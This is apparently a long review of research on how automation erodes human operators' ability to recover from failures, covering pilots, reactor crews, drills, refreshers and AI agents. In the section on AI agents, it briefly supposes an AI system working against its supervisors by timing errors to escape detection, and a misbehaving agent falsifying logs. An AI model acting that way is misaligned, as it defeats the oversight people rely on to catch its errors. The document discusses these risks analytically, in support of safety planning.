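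Sarter and Schroeder's (2001) experiment with airline pilots offers some support. They gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended what to do. Compared with having no aid, pilots made more correct decisions when the aids were right but did worse when the aids were wrong, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended an action. However, the pilots were following bad advice, so this is evidence of misplaced trust, not lost flying skill.

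*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 204 people, again students, directed simulated air traffic for an hour and a half. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the person decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the others, the automation itself moved one of the aircraft. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

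People with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but the share they resolved, which is the share recovered in the harm formula, was not significantly lower. A delay of 12 seconds may not matter when controllers have several minutes to separate two aircraft, but it would have used up all the time drivers had to respond in most of the driving experiments.

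Griffiths and colleagues also found that people missed more conflicts when they felt busier or more tired than usual. This finding does not fit well with the idea that automation harms recovery mainly by leaving people with too little to do.

### Why a sensible organisation might keep less skill

These experiments are too short to show what happens to practice over the years. Gan and Gan study that question with a mathematical model of an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. An example would be a software team that reviews code with an automated scanner.

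People and the checker each supply evidence about whether an error is present. If the two sources are independent, their evidence adds up:

d′² = 0.25 + trained skill + evidence from the checker

As with the engine gauges, d′ measures how well someone can tell errors from sound work. The 0.25 is what someone without special training contributes. The next table uses this formula to show how much skill adds to detection when 5% of sound work sets off a false alarm.

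| Checker | Errors detected with no trained skill | Errors detected with trained skill of 5 | Gain from skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 74.1% | 61.5 points |
| Weaker (adds 2.25) | 47.5% | 86.3% | 38.8 points |
| Best (adds 16) | 99.1% | 99.8% | 0.7 points |

The same reviewing skill adds 39 points with a weak checker but less than one point with the best checker, because the best checker leaves very few errors for even an excellent reviewer to find.

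Skill also costs money to maintain. In the illustration, people lose 15% of it every period unless the organisation pays for practice or training. It keeps paying as long as the last bit of skill prevents enough harm to cover its cost. With the best checker, skill earns almost nothing in ordinary times, and only 3% of working periods are followed by an interruption. So the organisation cuts back until it pays for a little training and no practice in routine work, and its staff's skill runs down. The checker then fails after a long spell of working well:

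| Checker | Skill kept | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The model assumes that nobody is complacent, that managers foresee the loss of skill, and that the organisation bears the full cost of every error it misses. If the organisation bore only 30% of that cost, it would keep even less skill, and with the intermediate checker its detection rate at the first failure would be 23% instead of 50%.

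In the illustration, better automation makes recovery much worse but still reduces total harm. During interruptions, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% of errors on average, while the one with the weaker checker misses 23.0%. Over the long run, including the periods when the checkers work, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8%, compared with 15.0% for the other.

That result assumes that errors are no more common during interruptions than at other times. They might be more common if, for example, a big software change both introduces errors and breaks the scanner. With each organisation's skill held at the level in the illustration, the two would miss the same total number of errors if errors were about 2.7 times as frequent during interruptions. Above that ratio, the organisation with the better checker would miss more errors overall.

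### What the model takes for granted

Gan and Gan chose the parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from any real organisation, so the exact percentages are not forecasts. The model can show that, under certain assumptions, good management may lead to poor recovery.

The most important assumption is that the checker does some of the same work as a skilled person. If a better checker makes an expert more useful, perhaps by producing findings that only an expert can interpret, the organisation has a reason to keep more skill. Even in the paper's formula, skill and a weak checker can reinforce each other when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms, but only if together they detect fewer than half of the errors.

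The model also assumes that everyone knows immediately when the checker has failed. Rebuilding therefore starts at once and takes effect from the next period, so detection climbs from 21.5% to 36.2% after one period and 62.6% after five. If the checker failed silently, the organisation would have no reason to start rebuilding.

In practice, training may take much longer to have an effect. Gan and Gan work through a separate example in which the organisation needs a skill level of 1, keeps 90% of its skill each period, and gets nothing from new training until four periods after the failure. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90 in the next period, then 0.81, then 0.73, so it falls short almost immediately. To have enough in all four periods it has to start with

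1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

The required reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took twelve periods to work, the organisation would need to start with about 3.2 times the required skill. This calculation is the same whatever caused skill to decline, and whether or not better automation contributed. It assumes that staff get no useful practice during the interruption, that no earlier trainees finish their courses, and that nobody outside can help. It also assumes that the interruption lasts. If the checker came back after two periods, 1.11 times the required skill would be enough.

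### When firms compete for skilled workers

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about which improvements matter. It models a firm whose AI system does the work better than its employees but sometimes fails. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through an employee. More involvement lowers current output but builds the skill the employee needs when the AI fails.

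They distinguish capability, which is how good the AI's work is when it functions, from reliability, which is how often it functions. If employees can't move to another firm, the firm has less reason to build their skill now when it expects the AI to become more reliable. Expecting a more capable AI doesn't change that incentive, because the employees' skill matters only when the AI is off. In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a more informative checker reduces investment in skill even if it fails exactly as often as before, because people in that model add information while the checker is working.

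Which model fits depends on the job. The model by Singh and colleagues fits a navigator on a self-docking ferry, who contributes little to a docking that goes well. Gan and Gan's model fits a code reviewer, who finds errors alongside the scanner every day.

In the model by Singh and colleagues, greater reliability also makes skill harder to maintain, because employees get practice when the AI fails. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of their numerical examples, an employee has to be involved in 75% of the work to keep a skill steady if the AI fails 20% of the time, and in 98% if it fails 1% of the time. But the researchers built this pattern in by assuming that people learn most from an AI that usually works and sometimes fails, so the model shows the consequences of Bainbridge's argument but can't confirm it.

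The effect also depends on whether employees can leave. They prefer jobs that build skills other employers will pay for, so a firm may keep them involved to attract them. In that case, a more capable AI can increase involvement because employees have more to learn from it. Mobility can also lead the firm to focus on its most skilled employees, who gain most in the labour market, instead of its least skilled, who are the cheapest to turn into a useful fallback. If employees care little about the skills a job builds, the firm invests less in them than it would if they couldn't leave, since it would be training people for its competitors.

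Even in theory, better automation doesn't always reduce human skill. The effect depends on whether the machine improves in quality or in reliability, and on who gains from the skill that remains.

### AI agents as the hardest case

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make the problem worse. An agent gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action and carries it out, so it covers all four stages. It can also do this for many kinds of task. A programmer's agent may take over planning, writing, testing and correcting code in the same month, whereas an autopilot takes away practice in flying. Singh and colleagues cite a report that AI generated about three-quarters of Google's new code in 2026, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approved it.

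People who supervise agents are often also using them to do their own work, so they have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is right and foreseeing what it might damage. Because an agent is meant to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail. Unlike a pilot rehearsing an engine failure, a programmer can't rehearse every way an agent might delete or alter files. When several agents work together, a failure may also start with one not passing information to another.

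Mitchell and colleagues add that careless supervision could reinforce itself. Developers commonly train language models on people's feedback, so if tired users approve poor work, later systems trained on those approvals may produce more of it.

Gan and Gan's model treats errors as accidents, but an attacker, or an AI system working against its supervisors, might introduce them when they are most likely to be missed. In the illustration, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors on average but 78.5% at the start of an interruption after a long working spell, so the average understates the risk from an opponent who waits for that moment.

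These are good reasons to expect worse recovery from each failure, but whether agents increase total harm also depends on how often they fail compared with the people or programs they replace. Mitchell and colleagues don't make that comparison.

### Could AI also help people recover?

AI can help with recovery. Hugging Face used agents to reconstruct its intrusion in hours instead of days, and Wickens and colleagues accept that an aid that keeps working can improve how people manage faults. In the life-support experiment, students with a working aid diagnosed about 100% of faults correctly at the first attempt, compared with 91% for those working by hand. Those with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds to diagnose a fault.

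Near the end of the same experiment, all three aids misdiagnosed one fault. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, although the experimenters had warned them to check. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the fault correctly. The number of students misled did not differ significantly with how much the aid did. Failing to look at the readings can explain only some of the errors, since 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who noticed the contradiction.

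On these figures, people with an aid are right about 100% of the time when it is right and 57% when it is wrong. If they kept following it at the same rate, the aid would have to be wrong about more than roughly one fault in five before they did worse than the 91% people manage by hand. They would be right in about 98% of cases with an aid that was wrong 5% of the time, and in about 79% with one that was wrong half the time.

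An AI assistant is most likely to be frequently wrong when it shares the fault it is supposed to diagnose. A second copy of a misbehaving agent, reading a log that the first copy has falsified, may repeat the mistake with equal confidence. An organisation that wants help with recovery therefore has more to gain from an assistant with different software and its own access to the evidence than from a slightly more capable version of the system that failed.

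Even an independent assistant doesn't remove the original problem. If it diagnoses every fault, the operators stop practising diagnosis, and they will be less able to manage when the assistant is wrong or, as Hugging Face found with the commercial models, unavailable.

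## What confidence in human recovery can rest on

An organisation that keeps people in reserve in case its automation fails is assuming that they can still do the job. Self-confidence is an operator's belief that they can do the task without the automation. Warranted confidence is the confidence in human recovery that the organisation can justify from recent evidence of performance. Lack of practice can erode both even when operators keep their skills, because operators may start to doubt themselves and the organisation may lack recent evidence of how well they perform.

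Skill and self-confidence can also come apart. Imagine that a self-docking ferry starts to misjudge its approach in a crosswind:

| | Confident navigator | Unconfident navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Takes over and docks safely | Could dock safely, but leaves the machine in charge too long |
| Unskilled | Takes over and makes the approach worse | Hesitates, and calls for help if there is time |

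Navigators who are unskilled but confident are usually the most dangerous. They turn down extra training, assure the company that the backup works, and may take control from a machine that was working adequately. Unskilled navigators who admit to doubts give the company a reason to act. This advantage disappears when a failure leaves no time to call for help, because freezing may then be as bad as steering badly.

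The company can't find its dangerous navigators by asking who feels ready, since the two confident ones give the same answer.

### Who takes manual control

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could leave three controllers on automatic or work them by hand, and they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own control. A statistical model based on these ratings and each person's general bias for or against automation accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave a similar result.

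Lee and his supervisor, Moray, published the main findings in 1994. People generally used the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and worked by hand when they trusted it less. The fit of the researchers' model is less impressive than it sounds, because the model also used each person's previous choice, and people tend to keep doing what they were doing. The pattern was evident only among operators who often switched between manual and automatic control.

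If the finding holds at work, operators with low self-confidence could get caught in a loop in which they leave more to the machine, get less practice, lose skill, and then have even less reason for self-confidence. Suppose skill, self-confidence and trust share a scale from 0 to 100, trust in the machine stays at 80, and self-confidence always equals skill. A month of manual work adds 2 points of skill, up to 100, and a month without it removes 3. An operator who starts at 82, above the level of trust, works by hand and reaches 100 after nine months. A colleague who starts at 78, below it, leaves the work to the machine and drops to 51 over the same period. If a better machine had raised both operators' trust to 85, the first operator would also have stopped practising and dropped to 55.

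The pasteurisation experiments support the first step of this loop, and the research on skill decay supports the second. The last step is less certain, because people may not notice that their skill is falling. To observe the whole loop, researchers would have to follow the same operators for months or years and repeatedly measure their self-confidence, manual work and skill. The loop also depends on operators being able to choose when to work manually, so pilots' self-confidence matters less if their airline's rules determine when they fly by hand.

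### A decline that people may not notice

Macnamara and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI assistance could speed up skill decay and hold back learners without their noticing. Their argument is theoretical, but an example shows how this could happen. Suppose an engineer finds 70% of the faults in a program alone and 95% with an assistant. Two years later, the engineer finds only 50% alone but still finds 93% with the assistant. Because everyday results have fallen by only two points, the engineer has little reason to suspect that unaided performance has fallen by 20.

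Lee and See's *Trust in automation* has three terms for mismatches of this kind. The terms describe people's trust in machines, but they also fit self-confidence. Calibration is how closely trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes, and specificity is how well people distinguish between its functions. The engineer's self-confidence has poor resolution, because a large loss of skill barely affects it. A pilot who is rightly confident about handling the controls but wrongly extends that confidence to navigating without the computer has a problem of specificity.

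People's ratings of their own skill may be unreliable. In 2006 Davis and colleagues reviewed 20 comparisons between doctors' self-assessments and outside measures of their competence, and found little, no, or an inverse relationship in 13 of them. The self-assessments appeared least accurate among the least skilled doctors and among the most confident. Chance can exaggerate this pattern, since a doctor who does unusually badly on the day of the test will look overconfident. The review compared doctors at a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether they notice when their skills decline.

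Pilots, at least, have long suspected that automation erodes their skills. In a survey of Boeing 757 pilots that Wiener published in 1989, many worried about losing their flying skills, and most said they flew part of each trip by hand to maintain them. Such practice can give false reassurance, because pilots may believe they are in practice when they have been practising an easier task. Of the 16 airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested, 11 said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but left the flight director's steering bars on. The researchers think this is probably not enough to maintain pilots' instrument scanning.

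There is no direct evidence that experienced operators lose skill without noticing. A survey of worried pilots doesn't identify which of them have got worse, and a single skills test gives no earlier score for comparison. Researchers would need to ask operators to predict how well they would score without automation, test them, and repeat both steps over several years of working with automation. If scores fell but predictions did not, the operators would not have noticed their decline.

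### Putting a number on human recovery

An organisation therefore needs evidence other than its operators' opinions. Gan and Gan suggest that it should first specify an error that people must be able to detect, then work out what evidence they would have if the usual automated check were lost. It can then ask whether their skill would last until help or new training took effect. It cannot answer these questions by naming reviewers in a process diagram or counting course hours.

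Even regulators may lack basic data. In 2013 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, Gan and Gan report, a government auditor found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so. It also had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient in manual flight.

The nuclear industry has gone furthest in quantifying human recovery. Human reliability analysts define a task, estimate a basic probability of failure, and adjust it for conditions such as stress or poor displays. Engineers then use the result in a plant's risk calculation alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves.

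The best-known curve of diagnosis failure against time comes from a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. The curve gives the probability that a control-room crew will not yet have diagnosed a single abnormal event after a given time. The table compares this curve with a hypothetical crew whose diagnosis times are log-normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The crew's median diagnosis time is 8 minutes when it is in practice and 12 minutes when it is not.

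| Minutes available | Handbook | Invented crew, in practice | Invented crew, out of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 20 | 1% | 3.3% | 15% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 0.01% | 0.003% | 0.06% |

Being out of practice makes this crew only 50% slower, but with 20 minutes available it fails more than four times as often.

Swain and Guttmann based their curve largely on expert judgement, and their 1% at 20 minutes could plausibly be anything from 0.1% to 10%. Analysts also have only crude ways to allow for skill decay. SPAR-H, a simpler NRC method from 2005, starts with a 1% failure rate for diagnosis and multiplies it by ten if the crew's experience and training are "low". Analysts may consider how long ago the training took place, but they have to rate experience and training as low, nominal or high. Years of gradual decay will therefore either leave the estimate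 unchanged or raise it tenfold.

Simulator data have given these methods mixed support. In the 1980s the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for American utilities, timed reactor crews to test a related set of curves. The curves were based on the assumption that response times would follow different patterns depending on whether crews acted from habit, followed rules or reasoned from first principles. The data did not support this assumption, and the institute revised the method.

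A later international study, with reports from 2009 onwards, asked teams of analysts to predict how crews would perform in a Norwegian simulator. Fourteen crews then dealt with a burst tube in a steam generator. Almost all isolated the damaged generator in time in the simple version, but about half failed to when some of the usual signs were missing. The analysts could often tell harder tasks from easier ones, but different teams' estimates for the same task could differ by a factor of ten or more, and they tended to be too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Such estimates are useful for finding weak points in a plant's plans, but they are poor evidence that a crew will fail only once in 1,000 attempts.

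### What a run of clean drills proves

Drills give more direct evidence, but an organisation needs a great many of them to establish a low failure rate. Suppose that a company runs 20 independent drills and its crews succeed in all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^20. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the company can't rule out at 95% confidence:

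p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After 20 drills without a failure, the most likely failure rate is below 14%, but the drills alone don't show how far below. If there had been one failure in the 20 drills, the upper limit would be about 22% instead of 14%.

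Drills can reveal unreliable crews much more easily than they can confirm that crews are reliable. Crews that fail half the time have about one chance in a million of getting through 20 drills without a failure. Crews that fail 5% of the time have more than a one-in-three chance.

The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent. If five crews do four drills each, a strong crew will tend to succeed in all four. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between drills by the same crew, the 20 drills give only as much information as about 10 or 11 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 25%.

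Results also lose value as they age. Suppose the company ran its 20 drills at a rate of five a year. If a fifth of the operators leave each year, only about half of those who took part in the first year's drills are still there for the last year's. Those who stayed may have lost some skill, and engineers may have changed the automation. If the company counts only the latest five drills, its limit is 45%. If it instead halves a result's weight for each year of age, it has the equivalent of about nine drills and a limit of about 27%. There is no general rule for choosing the discount, because skills fade at different rates.

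A drill refreshes participants' skills as well as testing them. The same crew may therefore perform worse eleven months later than on the day of the drill, and the result is even weaker evidence of how a crew that has never taken part would perform.

### Familiar drills and surprises

All these calculations assume that a drill resembles the real failure. Casner, Geven and Williams tested this in 2013 with 18 active airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The emergencies were a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*. When these happened just as they did in training, all 18 pilots responded correctly. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots took longer to respond. They often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal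 with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015).

By the formula above, 18 clean results leave a failure rate of up to 15% possible. But the second test showed that the familiar drills had measured an easier task, which the formula doesn't account for. Another 300 of these drills without a failure would have lowered the 15% limit to about 1% but left the pilots no better prepared for a surprise. Geven's explanation was that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and standard drills leave this step out.

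Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, note that the 2013 study reported no check on whether its pilots were surprised. They ran a more tightly controlled experiment with 20 airline pilots. After practising recoveries from stalls and other upsets, each pilot faced the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without. Before the unannounced stall, the researchers told the pilots that a test of sensory illusions was next. The stall began while the pilots were looking away from the instruments to rate how sick they felt.

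| What the pilot should have done | Pilots who did it when they expected the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Respond promptly to stall warnings and avoid later ones | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot met more of these criteria when surprised than when expecting the stall. Average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, although the distraction probably accounts for some of that. The pilots had practised the recovery earlier in the same session, so skill decay can't explain the difference. But their training was short, and Landman and colleagues accept that fully proficient pilots might cope better with surprise.

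Ten fewer pilots began with the right action, yet the pilots hardly seem to have noticed how much worse they did. On a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher score meant they were less sure how to respond, their average rose only from 2.8 to 3.5, a change that could be due to chance.

Even so, all 20 pilots recovered from both stalls without coming close to a critical safety limit. An examiner who required the correct first action would still have failed 4 of them in the announced stall and 14 in the unannounced one. An organisation therefore has to decide what counts as a failure before it can calculate a failure rate.

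These experiments suggest that certification by rehearsed scenarios tests only part of recovery. In a real emergency,

chance of recovery = chance of recognising the problem × chance of responding correctly once recognised

In a rehearsed scenario, pilots almost always recognise the problem in time because they know what is coming. If they respond correctly 98% of the time once they recognise a problem, but recognise only 70% of unexpected problems in time, they will pass about 98% of rehearsed tests but handle only about 69% of unexpected problems correctly.

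Rehearsed tests are still useful because a pilot who can't recover from an announced stall is unlikely to recover from an unannounced one, and because a standard test lets examiners treat every candidate alike. Surprise tests are harder to keep fair, since the first candidates may tell the others what happened. An examiner could choose at random from many variations and score only the first attempt, but the results would then be harder to compare.

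No set of test scenarios can cover every situation a pilot might face. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that fixed procedures will eventually be insufficient because advanced aircraft have too many possible states to list. An aircraft with 100 possible single failures has 4,950 possible pairs of failures. Passing a test on ten of the single failures is good evidence that a pilot can handle those ten, but weaker evidence that the pilot can handle anything that looks different in the cockpit.

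Simulators also lack the danger of a real failure. In *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance* (2015), Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan review evidence that threatening situations can impair even experts, because anxiety takes up attention and working memory. They also identified 212 crew errors in 12 airline accidents, but could not separate the effects of stress from those of workload, time pressure and unfamiliar tasks. Few well-controlled studies have tested expert pilots under stress. Landman's pilots reported about as much anxiety in the unannounced stall as in the announced one, so their results mostly reflect surprise with little added fear. A crew that handles an unannounced failure in a simulator may still do worse when their lives are at risk.

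## Keeping the ability to recover

An organisation that finds its operators unprepared for a failure can have them run the live system by hand occasionally, or practise in a simulator. It can also change the automation so that operators stay involved, or so that the system no longer needs a person to recover from a failure.

| Strategy | How it works | Main cost | Cause of poor recovery it addresses |
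|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work on the live system | People use the skill in their ordinary job | Slower or less precise work, and some added risk | Lost skill |
| Simulator practice | People rehearse failures too rare or dangerous to stage for real | Equipment, and time away from work | Lost skill, and some misplaced trust if the automation also fails in the exercises |
| Designs that keep the operator involved | The person keeps part of the task, or can see what the machine is doing | Less benefit from automation, or more handovers and displays | Being out of the loop, and lost skill if the person does the task |
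| Designs that need no rescuer | An automatic fallback, or the physics of the system, brings it to a safe state | Engineering, and failures nobody foresaw | All three, but only for the failures the designers foresaw |

### Practising on the live system

Manual work can give people a lot of practice in little extra time, because the work needs doing anyway. A pilot who lands by hand deals with real gusts and traffic and can practice this way several times a week, while simulator sessions are usually months apart. The research linking recent flying to precise flying also supports manual practice. It takes more extra time where the machine is much faster than the person, as in software review.

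But practice can also cause accidents. On 30 March 1967, a Delta Air Lines crew in New Orleans were practising a landing with two of their DC-8's four engines throttled back when they crashed into a residential area, killing all six people aboard and 13 on the ground. Airlines now rehearse such emergencies in simulators. Ordinary hand flying with all systems working is much less dangerous, but it still leaves more room for error than flying on autopilot and gives the other pilot more to watch.

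Suppose, as an invented example, that one flight in a million has a failure that only good hand flying can save. Ten million flights would include ten such failures. Pilots who recover 90% of the time would lose one aircraft, and pilots who recover 98% of the time would lose 0.2 on average. If the better pilots keep their skill by hand-flying one flight in ten, the practice prevents 0.8 accidents and is worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than 0.8 extra accidents over the one million hand-flown flights.

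Airlines can reduce the added risk of practising manual flying by choosing clear weather and quiet airports, but pilots then practise only the easier part of the skill. They also get little live practice at high altitude, where aircraft fly close together vertically and normally have to use the autopilot to hold their height. The crew of flight 447 had to take over in those conditions, so only a simulator could have prepared them.

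### Minimum practice in American law

Gan and Gan summarise the minimum practice that American law requires of reactor operators and airline pilots. Under 10 CFR 55.53, a reactor operator keeps an active licence by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, about a ninth of full-time work. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Under 10 CFR 55.59, operators also take an operating test every year and regularly practise both normal and abnormal events, including start-ups, losses of coolant and malfunctions of automatic controls, in a simulator where necessary.

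Under 14 CFR 121.439, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days, either in the type of aircraft they will fly or in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more under supervision, including one take-off with a simulated engine failure.

| Rule | Detection | Diagnosis | Intervention | State restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
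| Reactor operators' quarterly shifts, or 40 supervised hours | Yes, though usually on a healthy plant | Rarely | Mostly routine control | Rarely |
| Reactor operators' abnormal events and annual test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through start-ups |
| Pilots' three take-offs and landings | Little | No | Yes, in a healthy aircraft | No |
| Pilots' return after a lapse | Little, since they expect the engine failure | Little | Yes | No |

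An operator can spend all 56 hours watching a plant that runs perfectly. This helps the operator keep a sense of what normal looks like, but most practice at recovery comes from abnormal events. The pilots' rule requires much less time. If a pilot flies by hand for five minutes around each landing, three landings provide 15 minutes of practice in three months. Oddly, the rule requires only pilots who miss the deadline to practise an engine failure.

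Regulators can easily check a count of shifts or landings, but the count alone doesn't show that an operator can recover from a failure.

### Advice on hand flying since 2013

In January 2013, the FAA issued an alert encouraging hand flying in both training and ordinary flights. The agency cited an increase in manual handling errors and said that continuous use of automation does not reinforce flying skills. A working group of government and industry experts made a similar recommendation later that year, and so did the European regulator, EASA.

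A 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General showed the weakness of relying on encouragement, because the FAA could not readily tell whether pilots were following its advice. According to *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025), a second FAA alert in 2017 recommended that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical. The FAA's broader 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path was also advisory.

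Since March 2019, U.S. airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the two problems the crew of flight 447 failed to overcome.

Leonidov found no requirement for regular manual practice at intervals shorter than the annual checks. The 90-day rule is a partial exception, but it doesn't specify how long pilots must fly by hand. His proposed training intervals are less reliable than this finding because he bases them partly on a 30% loss of mental flying skills over four months. He attributes that figure to Casner and colleagues, who tested their pilots only once and so could not have measured a loss over time.

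In November 2026 the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, an American government and industry group, warned about accidents in which private pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground or an obstacle. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports about 40 such accidents a year, roughly half of them fatal. The committee said that autopilots can hide ice, unbalanced fuel and faulty sensors, and it advised pilots to practise flying by hand. But in 11 of the 41 accidents it studied, all fatal, pilots navigating by sight had continued into cloud or poor visibility, a decision that more hand flying would not necessarily have changed.

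### What a 30-minute refresher preserves

Simulators let people practise handling failures repeatedly without putting anyone in danger, and let instructors score the results. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review that found simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training.

In *Is there one best way to support skill retention*, Frank and Kluge (2018) compared three kinds of refresher in experiments with 240 students. In a two-hour session, each student learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later most had a refresher lasting about 30 minutes, and a week after that everyone started the plant again without help. Start-up is also part of state restoration. In 2017 the US Chemical Safety Board warned plants recovering from Hurricane Harvey that start-up was especially hazardous, partly because operators run many normally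 automatic systems by hand.

The practice group started the plant four times and could consult the manual. The skill-test group had one attempt without the manual, after reading that a town's water supply depended on them. The symbolic-rehearsal group did exercises such as putting the steps in order and finding errors, but never ran the plant. In one experiment the steps always came in the same order, in another the last steps depended on a temperature, and in the third students had to carry out two sequences at once.

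The table shows how many litres of purified gas the average student produced on the first attempt in week 3. The percentages are relative to the week 1 average.

| Refresher | Fixed order | Order with a choice | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 207 (63%) | 106 (28%) | 294 (68%) |
| Skill test | 135 (37%) | 160 (39%) | 159 (33%) |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 113 | 1 (0%) | 157 (34%) |
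| None | 83 (25%) | 19 (5%) | 44 (9%) |

One percentage is missing because the published week 1 figure for that group appears to be a misprint. The others somewhat exaggerate the decline because they compare each student's best attempt in week 1 with their first attempt in week 3.

The practice group produced significantly more gas than the skill-test group only when students had to run two sequences at once. It also made fewer mistakes across all three experiments. But the practice group had four start-ups and the skill-test group had one, so the advantage may come from the amount of practice. Symbolic rehearsal had almost no benefit for the task that involved a choice. In 2014 the same researchers had found that testing people on carrying out a procedure worked better than testing only their knowledge of it.

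In Frank and Kluge's study, the skill test and the practice session each took about half an hour, but instructors could run practice for four people at once and tested students one at a time. It is therefore doubtful that the test takes less time, the reason Frank and Kluge give for suggesting that it may be the most worthwhile refresher.

In a later experiment that added stress, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (*Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, 2019) trained 76 students on the fixed-order task and gave about half of them the practice refresher a week later. Two weeks after training, some had to do a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of two unresponsive judges before starting the plant.

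On the first attempt, the two groups with a refresher averaged 257 and 276 litres, while the two without averaged 127 and 150. By the third attempt the difference was no longer significant, so the refresher mattered most when only one attempt counts. Stress did not significantly reduce production, but it made students forget more of the tank readings they had to take at the same time, and the refresher did not prevent this.

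The refresher also made no significant difference to scores on a knowledge test. An employer who gave only that test could have missed the difference in who could start the plant. But Kluge and colleagues point out that students took the test after five start-ups, which may have refreshed everyone's memory.

All these students were beginners, and the gaps lasted only weeks, but medical studies cover longer gaps. In the trial *Impact of a 3-Month Recall Using High-Fidelity Simulation or Screen-Based Simulation*, trainee doctors who had a refresher three months after a course on resuscitating newborns retained more at six months than those who did not. The refresher helped whether they used a realistic simulator or a screen, so an organisation may not always need the expensive equipment.

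*Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* reports that emergency doctors performed 15% worse six months after training than right after it. Performance then stayed level for some years, but doctors who had trained four years earlier did no better than untrained ones. The study compared different doctors at each interval, so differences between the groups may partly explain the level period.

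These results support short practice sessions every few months over long theory courses, but they don't establish the best interval for experienced operators. Instructors should also vary the failures, because familiar drills give operators much less practice at recognising a problem.

### Handing tasks back

Practice sessions do little to help an operator who loses track of the process mid-shift, so some designers want the automation to return tasks to the operator during normal work. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adaptable automation, in which the operator chooses how much the machine does, from adaptive automation, which adjusts by itself. An adaptive system might track a pilot's heart rate, brain activity or eye movements, take over tasks when the pilot is overloaded, and hand some back when the pilot has too little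 to do.

In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants in a simulated engine-monitoring task take over from the automation for a single ten-minute block. These participants later caught more of the problems the automation missed than people who had relied on it throughout. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the manual work probably helped by restoring their attention.

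But every handover has risks. People need time to settle after taking over, and automation that changes mode by itself can cause mode confusion. If sensor data wrongly suggest that a busy pilot is bored, the system adds to an already high workload. Vogl and colleagues recommend clearly signalling when and why control is changing hands. Handing control back at a fixed time avoids some of the confusion because the operator expects it, but the timing may not suit the workload.

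Adaptable automation lets operators choose which tasks to automate. This avoids surprise handovers, but choosing takes attention when the operator is busy. It also preserves skills only if operators choose to practise, and those with low self-confidence may never do so. Neither adaptable automation nor adaptive automation, in which the system makes the choice, gives much practice for emergencies if it returns tasks only in quiet periods.

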